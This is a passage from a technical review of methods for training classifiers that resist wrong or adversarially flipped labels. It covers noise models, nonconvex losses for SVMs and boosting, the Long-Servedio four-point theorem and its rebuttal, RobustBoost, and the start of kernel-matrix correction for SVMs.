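# Training classifiers that resist wrong and flipped labels: nonconvex losses, modified SVM kernels, corrected and weighted losses

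## How labels go wrong, and what a robust learner must achieve

A classifier is a rule that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify an email as spam or not spam, or a scanned page as a letter, invoice or form. In supervised learning, a program derives the rule from training examples, each of which pairs an input with a label naming its class. Some labels are usually wrong, because an annotator misreads a page, two categories have no agreed boundary, or somebody with access to the data changes labels on purpose. Label noise is any difference between the training labels and the true ones, with the inputs unchanged. When an attacker chooses the changes, it is usually called label flipping.

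Practitioners can find and correct wrong labels before training, or they can change the learning algorithm so that wrong labels do less harm. Researchers have changed the algorithm by using loss functions that limit the influence of any single example, by applying corrections computed from the label error rate, and by training against the worst changes an attacker could make.

### How many labels are wrong

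*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) gives the most thorough recent count of wrong labels. RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for document classification, with 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. Seven student annotators spent about two years reading every page, and a project lead reviewed each label they rejected or doubted. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% of pages labeled as resumes to 31.3% of those labeled as letters.

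Only part of that 10.5% fits the theory of label noise, which assumes that every input has exactly one true label in the set. Of all the pages, 3.8% belonged in a different category, 5.2% fitted no category, and 1.5% fitted more than one.

Labels on photographs are no more reliable. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k, the most widely reported benchmark in image recognition. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images that show no object from any of the thousand classes. They make no claim about the much larger training set. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had earlier put the share at no less than 6%, a minimum because they had people check only the labels that an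 algorithm flagged.

### Training as the minimisation of average loss

In binary classification, each example has a label y = +1 (positive) or y = −1 (negative). The classifier computes a real-valued score f(x) for an input x and predicts the sign of the score. The margin is the product z = y·f(x). It is positive when the prediction agrees with the label, and large when the score lies far on the correct side of zero. A loss function converts the margin into a penalty, and training searches for the f with the lowest average penalty over the training examples.

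Three losses come up often. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a negative margin z and 0 for a positive one, so its average is the error rate. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z), and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)).

| Margin z | −10 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge loss | 11 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic loss | 10.00 | 1.31 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

People care about the error rate, but it is hard to minimise directly. The 0-1 loss is flat on both sides of zero, so a small change to f usually leaves the loss unchanged and doesn't show which direction is better. The hinge and logistic losses are surrogates for it. Both are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never goes below the graph. If the score is linear in its parameters, the average loss is also convex in those parameters. Every local minimum is then a global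 one, and a descent method will find it.

A convex loss that slopes downward at zero has to keep growing as the margin becomes more negative, which is the drawback shown in the left-hand column of the table. Suppose a classifier correctly gives an input a score of +10, but the recorded label is wrong. The margin is then −10, and the hinge loss for this one example is as large as the total for eleven examples lying exactly on the decision boundary. The optimiser can reduce that loss by moving the boundary in the wrong direction.

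The support vector machine (SVM) combines the hinge loss with a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and a penalty on the length of the weight vector w. In its soft-margin primal form, training means solving

minimise over w and b:  ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

The surfaces on which the score equals +1 and −1 lie 2/‖w‖ apart, so a short w means a wide corridor between the classes. "Soft" refers to the sum: examples may sit inside the corridor or on the wrong side of it, at the hinge price. The constant C sets that price against the width of the corridor. When C is large, a few mislabelled examples can drag the boundary a long way. (The same problem has a dual form, in which the inputs enter only through a table of their pairwise similarities.)

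The average loss on a sample estimates the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole distribution of examples. With label noise, the risk under the true labels (the clean risk) can differ from the risk under the recorded labels (the noisy risk). A learner can measure only the noisy risk, but its users want a low clean risk, usually under the 0-1 loss.

### Models of accidental noise

The standard starting point is *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988). In their model, a source draws an input at random, then reports its true label with probability 1 − ρ and the opposite label with probability ρ. The flips are independent, and the noise rate ρ depends on neither the input nor its class. They called this the classification noise process; it is now known as random classification noise, symmetric noise or uniform noise. Their example is a customs official who learns to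 spot smugglers from past searches, some of which missed a hidden stash or caught a traveller after someone else had hidden contraband in their luggage.

Learning remains possible in this model, and the reason is a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose that a candidate rule is wrong on a fraction d of inputs. It disagrees with the recorded label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the rule right and the label wrong:

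d(1 − ρ) + (1 − d)ρ = ρ + d(1 − 2ρ).

The true rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a fraction ρ of the labels, which is less than for any other rule as long as ρ is below 1/2. With ρ = 0.2, a rule that is wrong on 10% of inputs disagrees with 26% of the labels, compared with 20% for the true rule. So the rule with the fewest disagreements will be close to the truth, given enough data. But noise has shrunk the gap between the two rules from ten percentage points to six, and the number of examples in Angluin and Laird's guarantee grows with the inverse square of the gap. Raising the noise rate from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies that number by nine. At ρ = 1/2 the gap vanishes and the labels carry no information. Angluin and Laird also showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general, which is another reason to use surrogate losses.

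Real labeling mistakes tend to be more common in one direction than the other. Larson and Leach moved 3,253 of the 25,000 pages that RVL-CDIP records as letters, about 13%, to the memo category. Of the 25,000 pages recorded as memos, they moved no more than 1.7% to all other categories combined. Class-conditional noise allows for this asymmetry. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) describe it with two rates: ρ+, the probability that a positive example is labeled negative, and ρ−, the probability that a negative example is labeled positive.

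Much of the later theory rests on what these rates do to the class probability. Write η(x) for the probability that an input x is truly positive. (It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even without noise, because the same observed features may belong to members of both classes.) A positive recorded label can arise in two ways. Either the true label is positive and survives, with probability (1 − ρ+)·η, or the true label is negative and flips, with probability ρ−·(1 − η). Adding the two and collecting terms gives

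noisy η = (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)·η + ρ−.

For ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.1 this is 0.6η + 0.1. An input that is certainly positive is labeled positive 70% of the time, and one that is certainly negative is labeled positive 10% of the time. The noise narrows the range of probabilities from [0, 1] to [0.1, 0.7] but preserves the order of inputs from least to most likely to be positive.

Unequal flip rates also move the correct threshold away from 1/2. An input with η = 0.6 should be classified as positive, but its noisy η is 0.46, so a learner that fits the recorded labels perfectly will classify it as negative. Uniform noise does not move the threshold, because when both rates equal ρ the formula becomes (1 − 2ρ)·η + ρ, which maps η = 1/2 to 1/2.

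Nearly every paper assumes that ρ+ + ρ− is below 1, and the formula shows why. If the rates sum to exactly 1, the factor in front of η is zero and noisy η equals ρ− for every input, so the recorded labels carry no information about the true ones. If they sum to more than 1, the factor is negative, and inputs that are more likely to be truly positive are less likely to be labeled positive.

No amount of data can reveal that this has happened. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) point out in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that any explanation of the data has a mirror image with the two classes swapped. In the worked example, rates of 0.3 and 0.1 produce exactly the same recorded labels as rates of 0.9 and 0.7 would if the true classes were swapped. Requiring the two rates to sum to less than 1 rules out the mirror image. One rate may still exceed 1/2 if the other is small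 enough.

Published error rates are easy to mistake for flip rates. Audits usually measure how often a recorded label is wrong, whereas ρ+ and ρ− measure how often examples from each true class are mislabeled. With 1,000 true positives and 1,000 true negatives, the rates above produce 800 positive labels, of which 100 (12.5%) are wrong, and 1,200 negative labels, of which 300 (25%) are wrong. Converting between these percentages and the flip rates requires knowing how common each class is.

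The most general of the random models lets the flip probability vary from input to input. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, replace the two constants with functions ρ+(x) and ρ−(x), and the formula for noisy η then holds at each x separately. They think one can reasonably expect human labellers to make more errors on intrinsically hard inputs, close to the border between classes.

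Some instance-dependent errors are much more regular than that. RVL-CDIP contains several hundred copies of a placeholder page for images that are not available online, most of them labeled as advertisements. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholder pages in the test set. The wrong label was the majority label for these pages, so more data labeled the same way would have reinforced the error.

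The same three noise models apply with more than two classes, but they must also specify which class a flipped label takes. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) gives the current definitions for K classes. Under uniform noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 other classes. Under class-conditional noise, the corruption depends on the true class, and under instance-dependent noise, it varies from sample to sample.

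### Flips that an attacker chooses

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that alter training data, labels or both, and that need no access to the system once it is in use. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels, either to lower accuracy overall or to cause a wrong answer on one particular input. The natural measure of the attack's strength is its budget, the number of labels the attacker can change. The attacker will choose the labels that do the most damage when changed, rather than flipping labels at random.

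How much noise a learner can withstand depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. Angluin and Laird contrast their own model, in which errors are independent and any noise rate below 1/2 is tolerable, with a malicious one, in which an adversary chooses both the example and its label on a random fraction of draws. In the malicious model, learning to within an error of ε is impossible once that fraction reaches ε. An attacker who can change only labels is weaker than this adversary, but the errors are still not independent.

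### Three meanings of "robust"

Papers on this subject routinely claim robustness, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

One meaning of robustness is noise tolerance, where a classifier trained on noisy labels is as accurate on clean data as one trained by the same method on clean labels. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) defines this for a pair consisting of a loss and a set of allowed scoring functions. The pair is tolerant to uniform noise if, for every clean distribution and every noise rate ρ below 1/2, minimising the noisy risk gives the same clean error rate as minimising the clean risk. Hu and Ma use essentially the same definition for deep networks.

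A noise-tolerant method does not necessarily produce a good classifier. Van Rooyen and colleagues note that a loss that equals zero everywhere is noise-tolerant, because it is useless for choosing a classifier with or without noise. A less artificial example is a linear classifier facing four equal clusters at the corners of a square, with diagonally opposite corners in the same class. No straight line classifies more than three of the four clusters correctly, so even a perfectly noise-tolerant linear method can reach at most 75% accuracy. The definition of noise tolerance also covers only exact minimisers of the risk, not a network with millions of parameters trained on a finite sample. Hu and Ma show that, with two representative robust losses, test accuracy rises early in training and then stalls or falls under several kinds of noise, as the network starts to fit the wrong labels.

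Consistency, a different requirement, means that the error rate on clean data approaches the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any classifier could have, as the number of noisy examples grows. Natarajan and colleagues prove this for class-conditional noise with known rates, provided that the set of allowed functions grows with the sample. Blanchard and colleagues prove it without known rates, but they need an extra condition on how much the two classes may resemble each other.

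Van Rooyen and colleagues show that when f can be any function, the ordinary surrogate losses still lead to the best classifier under uniform noise, because η crosses 1/2 in the same places as it does without noise. The serious trouble with convex losses arises when f must come from a limited family, such as the linear functions.

A consistent method may still need a great deal of data. Suppose the probability that a label is flipped depends on the input but not on the true class, and let ρ_max be its highest value. Menon and colleagues show that a classifier's excess error on clean labels, meaning its error above the best achievable, is at most its excess error on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2ρ_max. If ρ_max is 0.4, the divisor is 0.2, so an excess error of one percentage point on the noisy labels could mean as much as five points on the clean ones.

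Worst-case robustness requires the classifier, or a particular prediction, to withstand every possible choice of up to k flipped labels, regardless of how probable each choice is. Neither noise tolerance nor consistency guarantees this. Consider a classifier that takes a majority vote among the five training examples nearest to an input, all of which are truly positive. Under uniform noise with ρ = 0.1, the chance that three or more of the five labels flip and overturn the vote is about 0.9%. An attacker who knows which input matters needs exactly three flips to overturn it, regardless of the training set's size. If all five recorded labels are positive and the attacker has not yet acted, counting the votes shows that two flips cannot overturn the result.

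## Nonconvex losses, and the proof that convex ones can fail, 2006 to 2010

An example's influence on the decision boundary depends on the slope of the loss at its margin. As the margin falls, the slope of a convex loss gets steeper or stays the same, so examples far on the wrong side of a reasonably good boundary have at least as much influence as any others, even though they are the most likely to have wrong labels. The hinge loss has the same slope at every margin below 1, which limits the influence of any one example but still gives every misclassified example the maximum, however far it is on the wrong side.

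The simplest remedy is to clip the loss:

clipped hinge(z) = min(1, max(0, 1 − z)).

For positive margins nothing changes. For negative ones the loss is flat at 1, so an example with a margin of −10 has a loss of 1 instead of 11, and moving the boundary slightly toward it does not reduce its loss. The loss is no longer convex, because its slope falls from 0 to −1 at z = 0, and the average loss may now have several local minima. Statisticians and learning theorists had written about such losses for years, but few people trained with them. Two papers from 2006 offered practical ways to train with them.

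### Training an SVM with a clipped hinge

Xu, Crammer and Schuurmans (2006), in *Robust Support Vector Machine Training via Convex Outlier Ablation*, give each training example a switch v between 0 and 1, and replace its hinge loss by

v · max(0, 1 − z) + (1 − v).

With v = 1 this is the ordinary hinge loss. With v = 0 the example drops out of training and adds a fixed penalty of 1 to the loss. Without this penalty, the learner could reduce the loss to zero by dropping every example. The expression is linear in v, so the best value is always at one end of the range, 1 if the hinge loss is below 1 and 0 if it is above. Choosing the v values and the weights together is therefore equivalent to minimising the clipped hinge.

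Xu and colleagues point out that the obvious way to solve it, alternating between fitting an SVM with the switches fixed and resetting the switches, gets stuck immediately. The first SVM misclassifies some examples, and the reset then turns all of them off, leaving no examples that show the first boundary was wrong.

Xu and colleagues instead relax the problem into a convex one. In the dual form of the SVM, the switches appear only as the vector v and as the matrix of products vᵢvⱼ. Replacing those products with a free matrix M makes the objective convex in v and M together, so the only nonconvex part left is the requirement that M equal vvᵀ. They require only that M − vvᵀ have no negative eigenvalues, which turns training into a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that can be solved in polynomial time. The answer is approximate, and its switches may take values between 0 and 1.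 A low value doesn't necessarily mark an outlier, so for detecting outliers they propose a variant that drops the fixed penalty and lets the learner discard a specified share of the examples.

In Xu and colleagues' synthetic test, each training set had 20 points from each of two overlapping Gaussian classes and 10 randomly labelled points on a distant ring. As the ring moved outward, the ordinary SVM's error rose considerably, while the robust versions' error rose much less. Because the ring points were far from the other data as well as randomly labelled, the test was easier for a method that ignores outliers than a test with label noise alone would be. On ten pairs of speech sounds from the TIMIT corpus, with no added noise, the robust SVMs were significantly better than the ordinary one on six pairs and indistinguishable from it on four. Each of those training sets had 100 examples, and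 Xu and colleagues put the practical limit for their solver at a few hundred examples.

Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006), in *Trading Convexity for Scalability*, had a different motive. The final boundary of an SVM depends only on its support vectors, the examples that still pull on it, and every misclassified training example is one. Their number grows in proportion to the data, which makes large SVMs slow. Flattening the loss below some margin s removes the worst-classified examples from the list. Their ramp loss is the difference of two hinges:

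R(z) = max(0, 1 − z) − max(0, s − z).

It equals the hinge loss for z ≥ s and stays at 1 − s for z < s. It is the clipped hinge of Xu and colleagues when s = 0, and a symmetric loss when s = −1. It approaches the hinge loss as s goes to −∞.

The first of the two hinges is convex and the second, with its minus sign, is concave, which suits an existing method called the concave-convex procedure. It works as follows:

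1. Train an ordinary SVM, or start from one trained on a subset of the data.
2. Find the examples whose margins are below s. For each, replace the concave part of the loss by its tangent, which cancels the slope of the hinge and leaves the example with no pull at its current margin.
3. Solve the resulting convex problem, which is an SVM with shifted bounds on its dual variables.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the list of examples below s stops changing.

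A concave function never rises above its tangent, so no round can increase the true objective. The number of possible lists is finite, so the procedure stops.

| Data set | Test error, hinge | Test error, ramp | Support vectors, hinge | Support vectors, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 8.8% | 8.8% | 983 | 865 |
| Banana | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1,029 | 891 |
| USPS digits, 10% label noise | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3,317 | 601 |
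| Adult | 15.1% | 15.0% | 11,347 | 4,588 |

The third row of these results from Collobert and colleagues matters most for label noise. With a tenth of the labels wrong, clipping removed more than four fifths of the support vectors but did not change accuracy, so the convex SVM was already handling the noise well. Collobert and colleagues doubted that nonconvex losses were generally more accurate, and described the improvements in earlier work as modest. In 2006, then, there was a good intuitive argument against convex losses but little evidence that they failed in practice.

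### The same idea in boosting

Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote over many simple rules, adding one rule at a time. Before each round, it gives more weight to the training examples that the current vote misclassifies. An example's weight is the downward slope of a loss at its margin z. AdaBoost, the best-known version, uses the exponential loss e^(−z), and LogitBoost uses the logistic loss.

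Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos (2008), in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, arrived at a nonconvex alternative by reversing the usual order of design. Instead of choosing a loss and working out the lowest risk it allows at each class probability η, they choose the lowest risk as a function of η and derive the loss. Taking η(1 − η) and a logistic conversion from scores to probabilities gives the Savage loss:

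φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(2z))².

If p = 1/(1 + e^(−2z)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded label, the Savage loss is (1 − p)², which can't exceed 1. The table shows the weight each of the three losses puts on an example.

| Margin z | −10 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (AdaBoost) | 22,026 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Logistic (LogitBoost) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
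| Savage (SavageBoost) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

AdaBoost gives one confidently misclassified example as much weight as 22,000 examples on the boundary. LogitBoost never gives an example a weight above 1. SavageBoost, which minimises the Savage loss, gives the most weight to examples just on the wrong side of the boundary and almost none to those far beyond it. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos report that SavageBoost was less sensitive to outliers than AdaBoost, RealBoost and LogitBoost, and converged in fewer iterations. Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues argued in *On the Design of Robust Classifiers for Computer Vision* (2010) that a robust loss should also penalise large positive margins, and built another boosting algorithm, TangentBoost, on that principle.

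### Four points that defeat every convex potential

Long and Servedio (2008), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that no convex potential can solve the problem of label noise, at least for a linear score. A convex potential is a convex, nonincreasing loss that has a continuous derivative, slopes downward at zero, and tends to 0 for large margins. The exponential and logistic losses both qualify. LogitBoost's bounded weights make it more tolerant of noise than AdaBoost, which had suggested that a still gentler convex loss might be enough.

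The proof needs only four training points in the plane, all truly positive, and a small number γ:

- (1, 0), the "large margin" point;
- (γ, −γ), which occurs twice, the "penalizers";
- (γ, 5γ), the "puller".

The score is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, with no constant term. The weights (1, 0) give all four points a positive score, so they classify the clean data perfectly. Each label is then flipped with probability ρ. The theorem is that for any ρ strictly between 0 and 1/2, and any convex potential, there is a γ for which the weights that minimise the noisy risk misclassify both copies of the doubled point. The resulting classifier is right on two of the four points, the same accuracy as random guessing.

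The first point, (1, 0), causes the difficulty. The other three lie close to the origin, so large weights are needed to give them comfortable margins. But a large a₁ gives (1, 0) a very large score, and the fraction ρ of its copies with flipped labels then has a very negative margin, which adds a large loss under any convex potential. This keeps a₁ small. The second weight has no effect on the score of (1, 0), so raising a₂ can reduce the total loss without making those margins worse. Each unit increase in a₂ raises the puller's score by 5γ and lowers the two penalizers' scores by a combined 2γ. If γ is small enough, the minimum lies where a₂ is greater than a₁, which makes the penalizers' score, γ(a₁ − a₂), negative.

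The proof makes this exact. Let h(z) = (1 − ρ)φ′(z) − ρφ′(−z), the slope of the noisy loss for a positive point with score z. It never decreases as z grows, and it is negative at 0 and positive for large z. At the minimum, both partial derivatives of the risk are zero:

h(a₁) + 2γ·h(γ(a₁ − a₂)) + γ·h(γ(a₁ + 5a₂)) = 0

−2·h(γ(a₁ − a₂)) + 5·h(γ(a₁ + 5a₂)) = 0.

Long and Servedio look for a solution with a₂ = (1 + γ)a₁, which puts the penalizers just on the wrong side. For each γ, the second equation can be satisfied by a suitable value of the product γa₁; call it ε. The first equation then reduces to

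h(ε/γ) = −6γ·h((6 + 5γ)ε).

As γ shrinks toward 0, the left side approaches a positive number and the right side approaches 0. As γ grows, the left side falls below 0 and the right side stays positive. Both change continuously, so at some γ they are equal. The risk is convex, so a point where both derivatives are zero is a global minimum. The optimiser has therefore worked correctly, and the error comes from the loss it was given to minimise.

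A numerical case of the four-point problem is easy to work out with the logistic loss, though Long and Servedio don't compute one. With ρ = 0.1, the slope is h(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) − 0.9. For γ = 0.05, solving the two equations numerically gives weights of about (2.92, 3.54).

| Point | Score | h at that score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.92 | 0.049 |
| (0.05, −0.05), twice | −0.03 | −0.408 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 1.03 | −0.163 |

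Substituting these values gives 0.049 − 0.1 × 0.408 − 0.05 × 0.163 ≈ 0 for the first equation and 2 × 0.408 − 5 × 0.163 ≈ 0 for the second. The average noisy loss at this minimum is 0.541. The lowest average noisy loss for any multiple of (1, 0) is 0.564, at about (3.04, 0), so a classifier that gets every point right has a higher logistic loss than one that gets half of them wrong. At this noise rate, the failure occurs for every γ below about 0.057. Above that, the classifier that minimizes the logistic loss gets all four points right.

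The hinge loss has a corner, so it falls outside the definition of a convex potential, but the same data defeats it. Without a penalty on the length of the weights, its minimum for ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05 is at (1, 3.8), where the penalizers have a score of −0.14. The average noisy losses show what clipping changes:

| Weights | Points right | Hinge | Clipped hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3.8) | 2 of 4 | 0.656 | 0.543 |
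| (20, 0) | 4 of 4 | 0.675 | 0.100 |

At (20, 0), each flipped copy of the large-margin point has a hinge loss of 21 and a clipped hinge loss of 1. This difference alone reverses the ranking, and 0.100 is the lowest possible clipped loss on this data.

In a longer journal version, Long and Servedio (2009) showed that two forms of regularisation don't help. Stopping early fails because, if the four points are rotated about the origin by the right angle, the bad minimum lies on a coordinate axis, and a booster that changes one weight per round reaches it in the first round. Using a different data set, they showed that limiting the total size of the weights also fails if the limit is fixed in advance. This second result has less to do with noise, because their argument makes γ so small that the loss is practically a straight line over the permitted weights, and the same limit would then produce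 the same error on clean labels.

They also ran an experiment with 21 features, each either +1 or −1. A simple majority vote over the features classifies every clean example correctly, so with 10% of the labels flipped it would disagree with about 10% of them. After 100 rounds, AdaBoost disagreed with 33%, LogitBoost with 30%, and MadaBoost, a version of AdaBoost whose loss grows only linearly for negative margins, with 27%. These are errors on the training data, so the boosters were underfitting rather than memorising the wrong labels.

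### Is the loss or the model to blame?

Fifteen years after the theorem appeared, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) accepted it but argued, in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, that the failure comes from the linear model and not from the convex loss, which most of the literature had blamed.

They start from an apparent contradiction. The logistic loss is "proper", meaning its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. In the four-point problem with ρ = 0.1, every point carries a positive label 90% of the time, so a proper loss should lead to a prediction of 0.9 everywhere and classify all four points as positive. A prediction of 0.9 requires a score of about 2.2. A linear score without a constant term can't equal 2.2 at all four points, because a score of 2.2 at (1, 0) fixes a₁ at 2.2, and the other points then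 require conflicting values of a₂.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) describe a booster called ModaBoost in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, the preprint of the same work. ModaBoost can build several kinds of model while minimising the same convex losses. When it builds linear classifiers on the four-point data, it fails as the theorem predicts, within two rounds for the square loss. When it builds decision trees, the first leaf already outputs the right probability for every point. Nearest-neighbour classifiers also succeed. They tried three standard losses and an asymmetric one made for the purpose, and each time the outcome depended on the kind of model, not the loss.

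The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Long and Servedio had already explained that their argument depends on restricting the learner to linear scores. If any function is allowed, they wrote, a learner can give all its errors the same loss by classifying every example with the same low confidence. They also cited boosters that tolerate random noise by building branching programs instead of weighted votes. Van Rooyen and colleagues later supported this explanation with a result that ordinary surrogate losses are safe under uniform noise when f can be any function.

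A more flexible model removes the bias that Long and Servedio discovered but makes it easier to memorise wrong labels, so the reply by Mansour and colleagues should not be read as a recommendation to use such a model and ignore noise. They assume that the learner trains on the whole domain, with every point present under both its labels in the proportion 9 to 1. Any model that can treat the points separately can then learn the correct label for each by choosing the more frequent one. In most real data sets each input occurs once, with one label, and a classifier that uses only the nearest neighbour will reproduce any error in that neighbour's label.

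The failure can occur even with a constant term. A constant score of 2.2 would solve the problem for the four points alone, because all of them are positive. But if the data also includes a mirror image of each point, at −x with a negative label, the best constant is zero by symmetry and the original failure returns. The 21-feature data has this symmetry.

So the theorem should worry people who are committed to a linear score, for example because they have many features or need to explain the weights. The SVMs in Collobert and colleagues' comparison used a kernel that allows very flexible boundaries, which may be why the convex SVM did so well with a tenth of the labels wrong.

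### RobustBoost

Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, kept the weighted vote and changed the loss. RobustBoost develops an idea from his earlier boosters, which fix an error target in advance and give up on examples that are too far on the wrong side to be recovered in the remaining time. Its loss depends on the margin m and on a clock t that runs from 0 to 1:

Φ(m, t) = 1 − E((m − μ(t))/σ(t)), where E(a) = (1/√π) ∫ e^(−x²) dx, taken from −∞ to a.

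For any fixed t this is a smooth step down from 1 to 0, centred at μ(t) and with a width set by σ(t):

μ(t) = (θ − 2r)·e^(1−t) + 2r

σ²(t) = (σ_f² + 1)·e^(2(1−t)) − 1.

Here θ is the target margin, σ_f is the final width, which Freund sets to 0.1, and r is a constant determined by the error target. At t = 1 the formulas give μ = θ and σ = σ_f, so the final loss is close to a count of the examples with margins below θ.

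The weight of an example is again the slope of the loss, which is proportional to exp(−(m − μ)²/σ²), a bell curve centred at μ. (Freund prints 2σ² in the denominator, which doesn't match his loss.) With θ = 0 and an error target of 14%, the centre of the bell moves from a margin of about −1.9 to 0 during training, and σ shrinks from 2.5 to 0.1. Moderately misclassified examples therefore get the most weight at the start, and by the end almost all the weight is on examples near the boundary.

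In each round the algorithm adds a rule and advances the clock by amounts that leave the average loss unchanged. It also shrinks the old scores slightly to keep them from growing without limit. All margins start at zero, and r is chosen so that the initial average loss equals the error target. The average loss therefore stays at the target, and at the end it nearly equals the share of examples with margins below θ, so that share comes out close to the target. If the target is too low, the clock never reaches 1. Freund advises looking for the lowest target at which the algorithm finishes in a reasonable time.

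He tested it on Long and Servedio's 21-feature problem and on a problem from Mease and Wyner, in which the label depends on the sum of five of the 20 features. The table gives errors measured against the clean labels, on the training examples for the first problem and on a test set for the second.

| Problem | Flipped labels | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Servedio, θ = 0 | 10% | 24.3% | 22.6% | 5.5% |
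| Long and Servedio, θ = 0.2 | 10% | 24.3% | 22.6% | 0.9% |
| Mease and Wyner, θ = 1 | 10% | 11.5% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| Mease and Wyner, θ = 1 | 20% | 15.6% | 11.2% | 6.5% |

The first problem was designed to defeat convex losses, so the second is the fairer comparison. On the second, RobustBoost still makes roughly 40% fewer errors than LogitBoost. Both problems are synthetic, and Freund asks for more experiments, including some on real data. He reports no runs with clean labels. He set error targets of 14% and 15% with 10% noise and 25% with 20% noise, about what someone who knew the noise rates would have picked.

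### What the optimiser loses

The starting point can decide the result when the loss is clipped, but not when it is convex. The four-point problem provides an example, with ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05 as before, no constant term, and C large enough to make the penalty on the weights negligible. Here we run Collobert and colleagues' procedure on it with s = 0.

The ordinary SVM gives the starting weights (1, 3.8). The flipped copies of (1, 0) and of the puller have margins of −1, so the procedure rightly discards them. But the correctly labelled penalizers have margins of −0.14, also below 0, so it discards them too and keeps their flipped copies, which have margins of +0.14. The next SVM satisfies every remaining example with weights (1, 21). After that the set of discarded examples doesn't change, so the procedure stops with both penalizers still misclassified. The average clipped loss is 0.5,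 compared with 0.1 at (20, 0). The procedure would have stayed at (20, 0) if it had started there.

A flat loss treats mislabelled examples exactly like correctly labelled ones that the current classifier gets badly wrong. Training therefore needs to start from a classifier that is already roughly right, and the usual starting point is the solution to the convex problem, which noise may have spoiled. The semidefinite relaxation of Xu and colleagues doesn't depend on a starting point, but it requires so much computation that it is practical only for small data sets. None of these methods has a guarantee against label flips chosen by an attacker, though some later nonconvex methods do.

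Training with a nonconvex loss can be faster than training an ordinary SVM. Collobert and colleagues started their procedure from an SVM trained on a third of the noisy USPS data, or a tenth of the Adult data, and matched the ordinary SVM's accuracy. When tuned for speed, the procedure was more than twice as fast as the ordinary SVM on USPS and more than four times as fast on Adult, because later rounds had far fewer support vectors. The clipping point s still had to be tuned, and values between 0 and 1, which also discard examples on the correct side of the boundary, raised the test error on both data sets.

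## Correcting the kernel matrix of a support vector machine, 2011 onward

Flattening the loss lets an SVM ignore badly misclassified examples, but it makes training a nonconvex problem that the optimiser may not solve. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) proposed keeping the problem convex and changing the kernel matrix, the table of similarities from which the SVM learns. They had in mind spam filters and intrusion detectors, where an attacker may control part of the training data.

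### Where the labels enter

In the dual form of the SVM, training means choosing one number αᵢ for each example:

maximise over α:  Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼQᵢⱼ, where Qᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ),

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and its values for all pairs of training examples make up the kernel matrix. The linear kernel is the inner product x·x′. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by γ. It lets the SVM draw curved boundaries. Any such kernel is an inner product in some feature space, so the SVM is still linear there. A new input x gets the score

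f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b.

αᵢ is therefore the influence of example i on the classifier. An example with a margin above 1 has α = 0 and does not contribute to the score. One with a margin below 1 has α = C, the maximum the constraint allows. Only examples with a margin of exactly 1 can have values in between. With C = 100, a few mislabelled examples can each have an influence of 100 while most of the correctly labelled ones have none.

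The objective contains the labels only through Q. Flipping one label reverses the sign of every entry in that example's row and column, except for the diagonal entry, where the label multiplies itself. (The labels also appear in the constraint Σαᵢyᵢ = 0, which comes from the constant b, but the 2011 method leaves that constraint alone.)

### Averaging over possible flips

Biggio and colleagues assume that each label is wrong with the same probability μ, independently of the others, and replace Q by its expected value. For two different examples, the product yᵢyⱼ has the right sign if both labels are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − μ)² + μ². It has the wrong sign with probability 2μ(1 − μ). The difference between these probabilities is (1 − 2μ)², or 1 − S with S = 4μ(1 − μ). On the diagonal, yᵢ² is 1 whether or not the label is wrong. So

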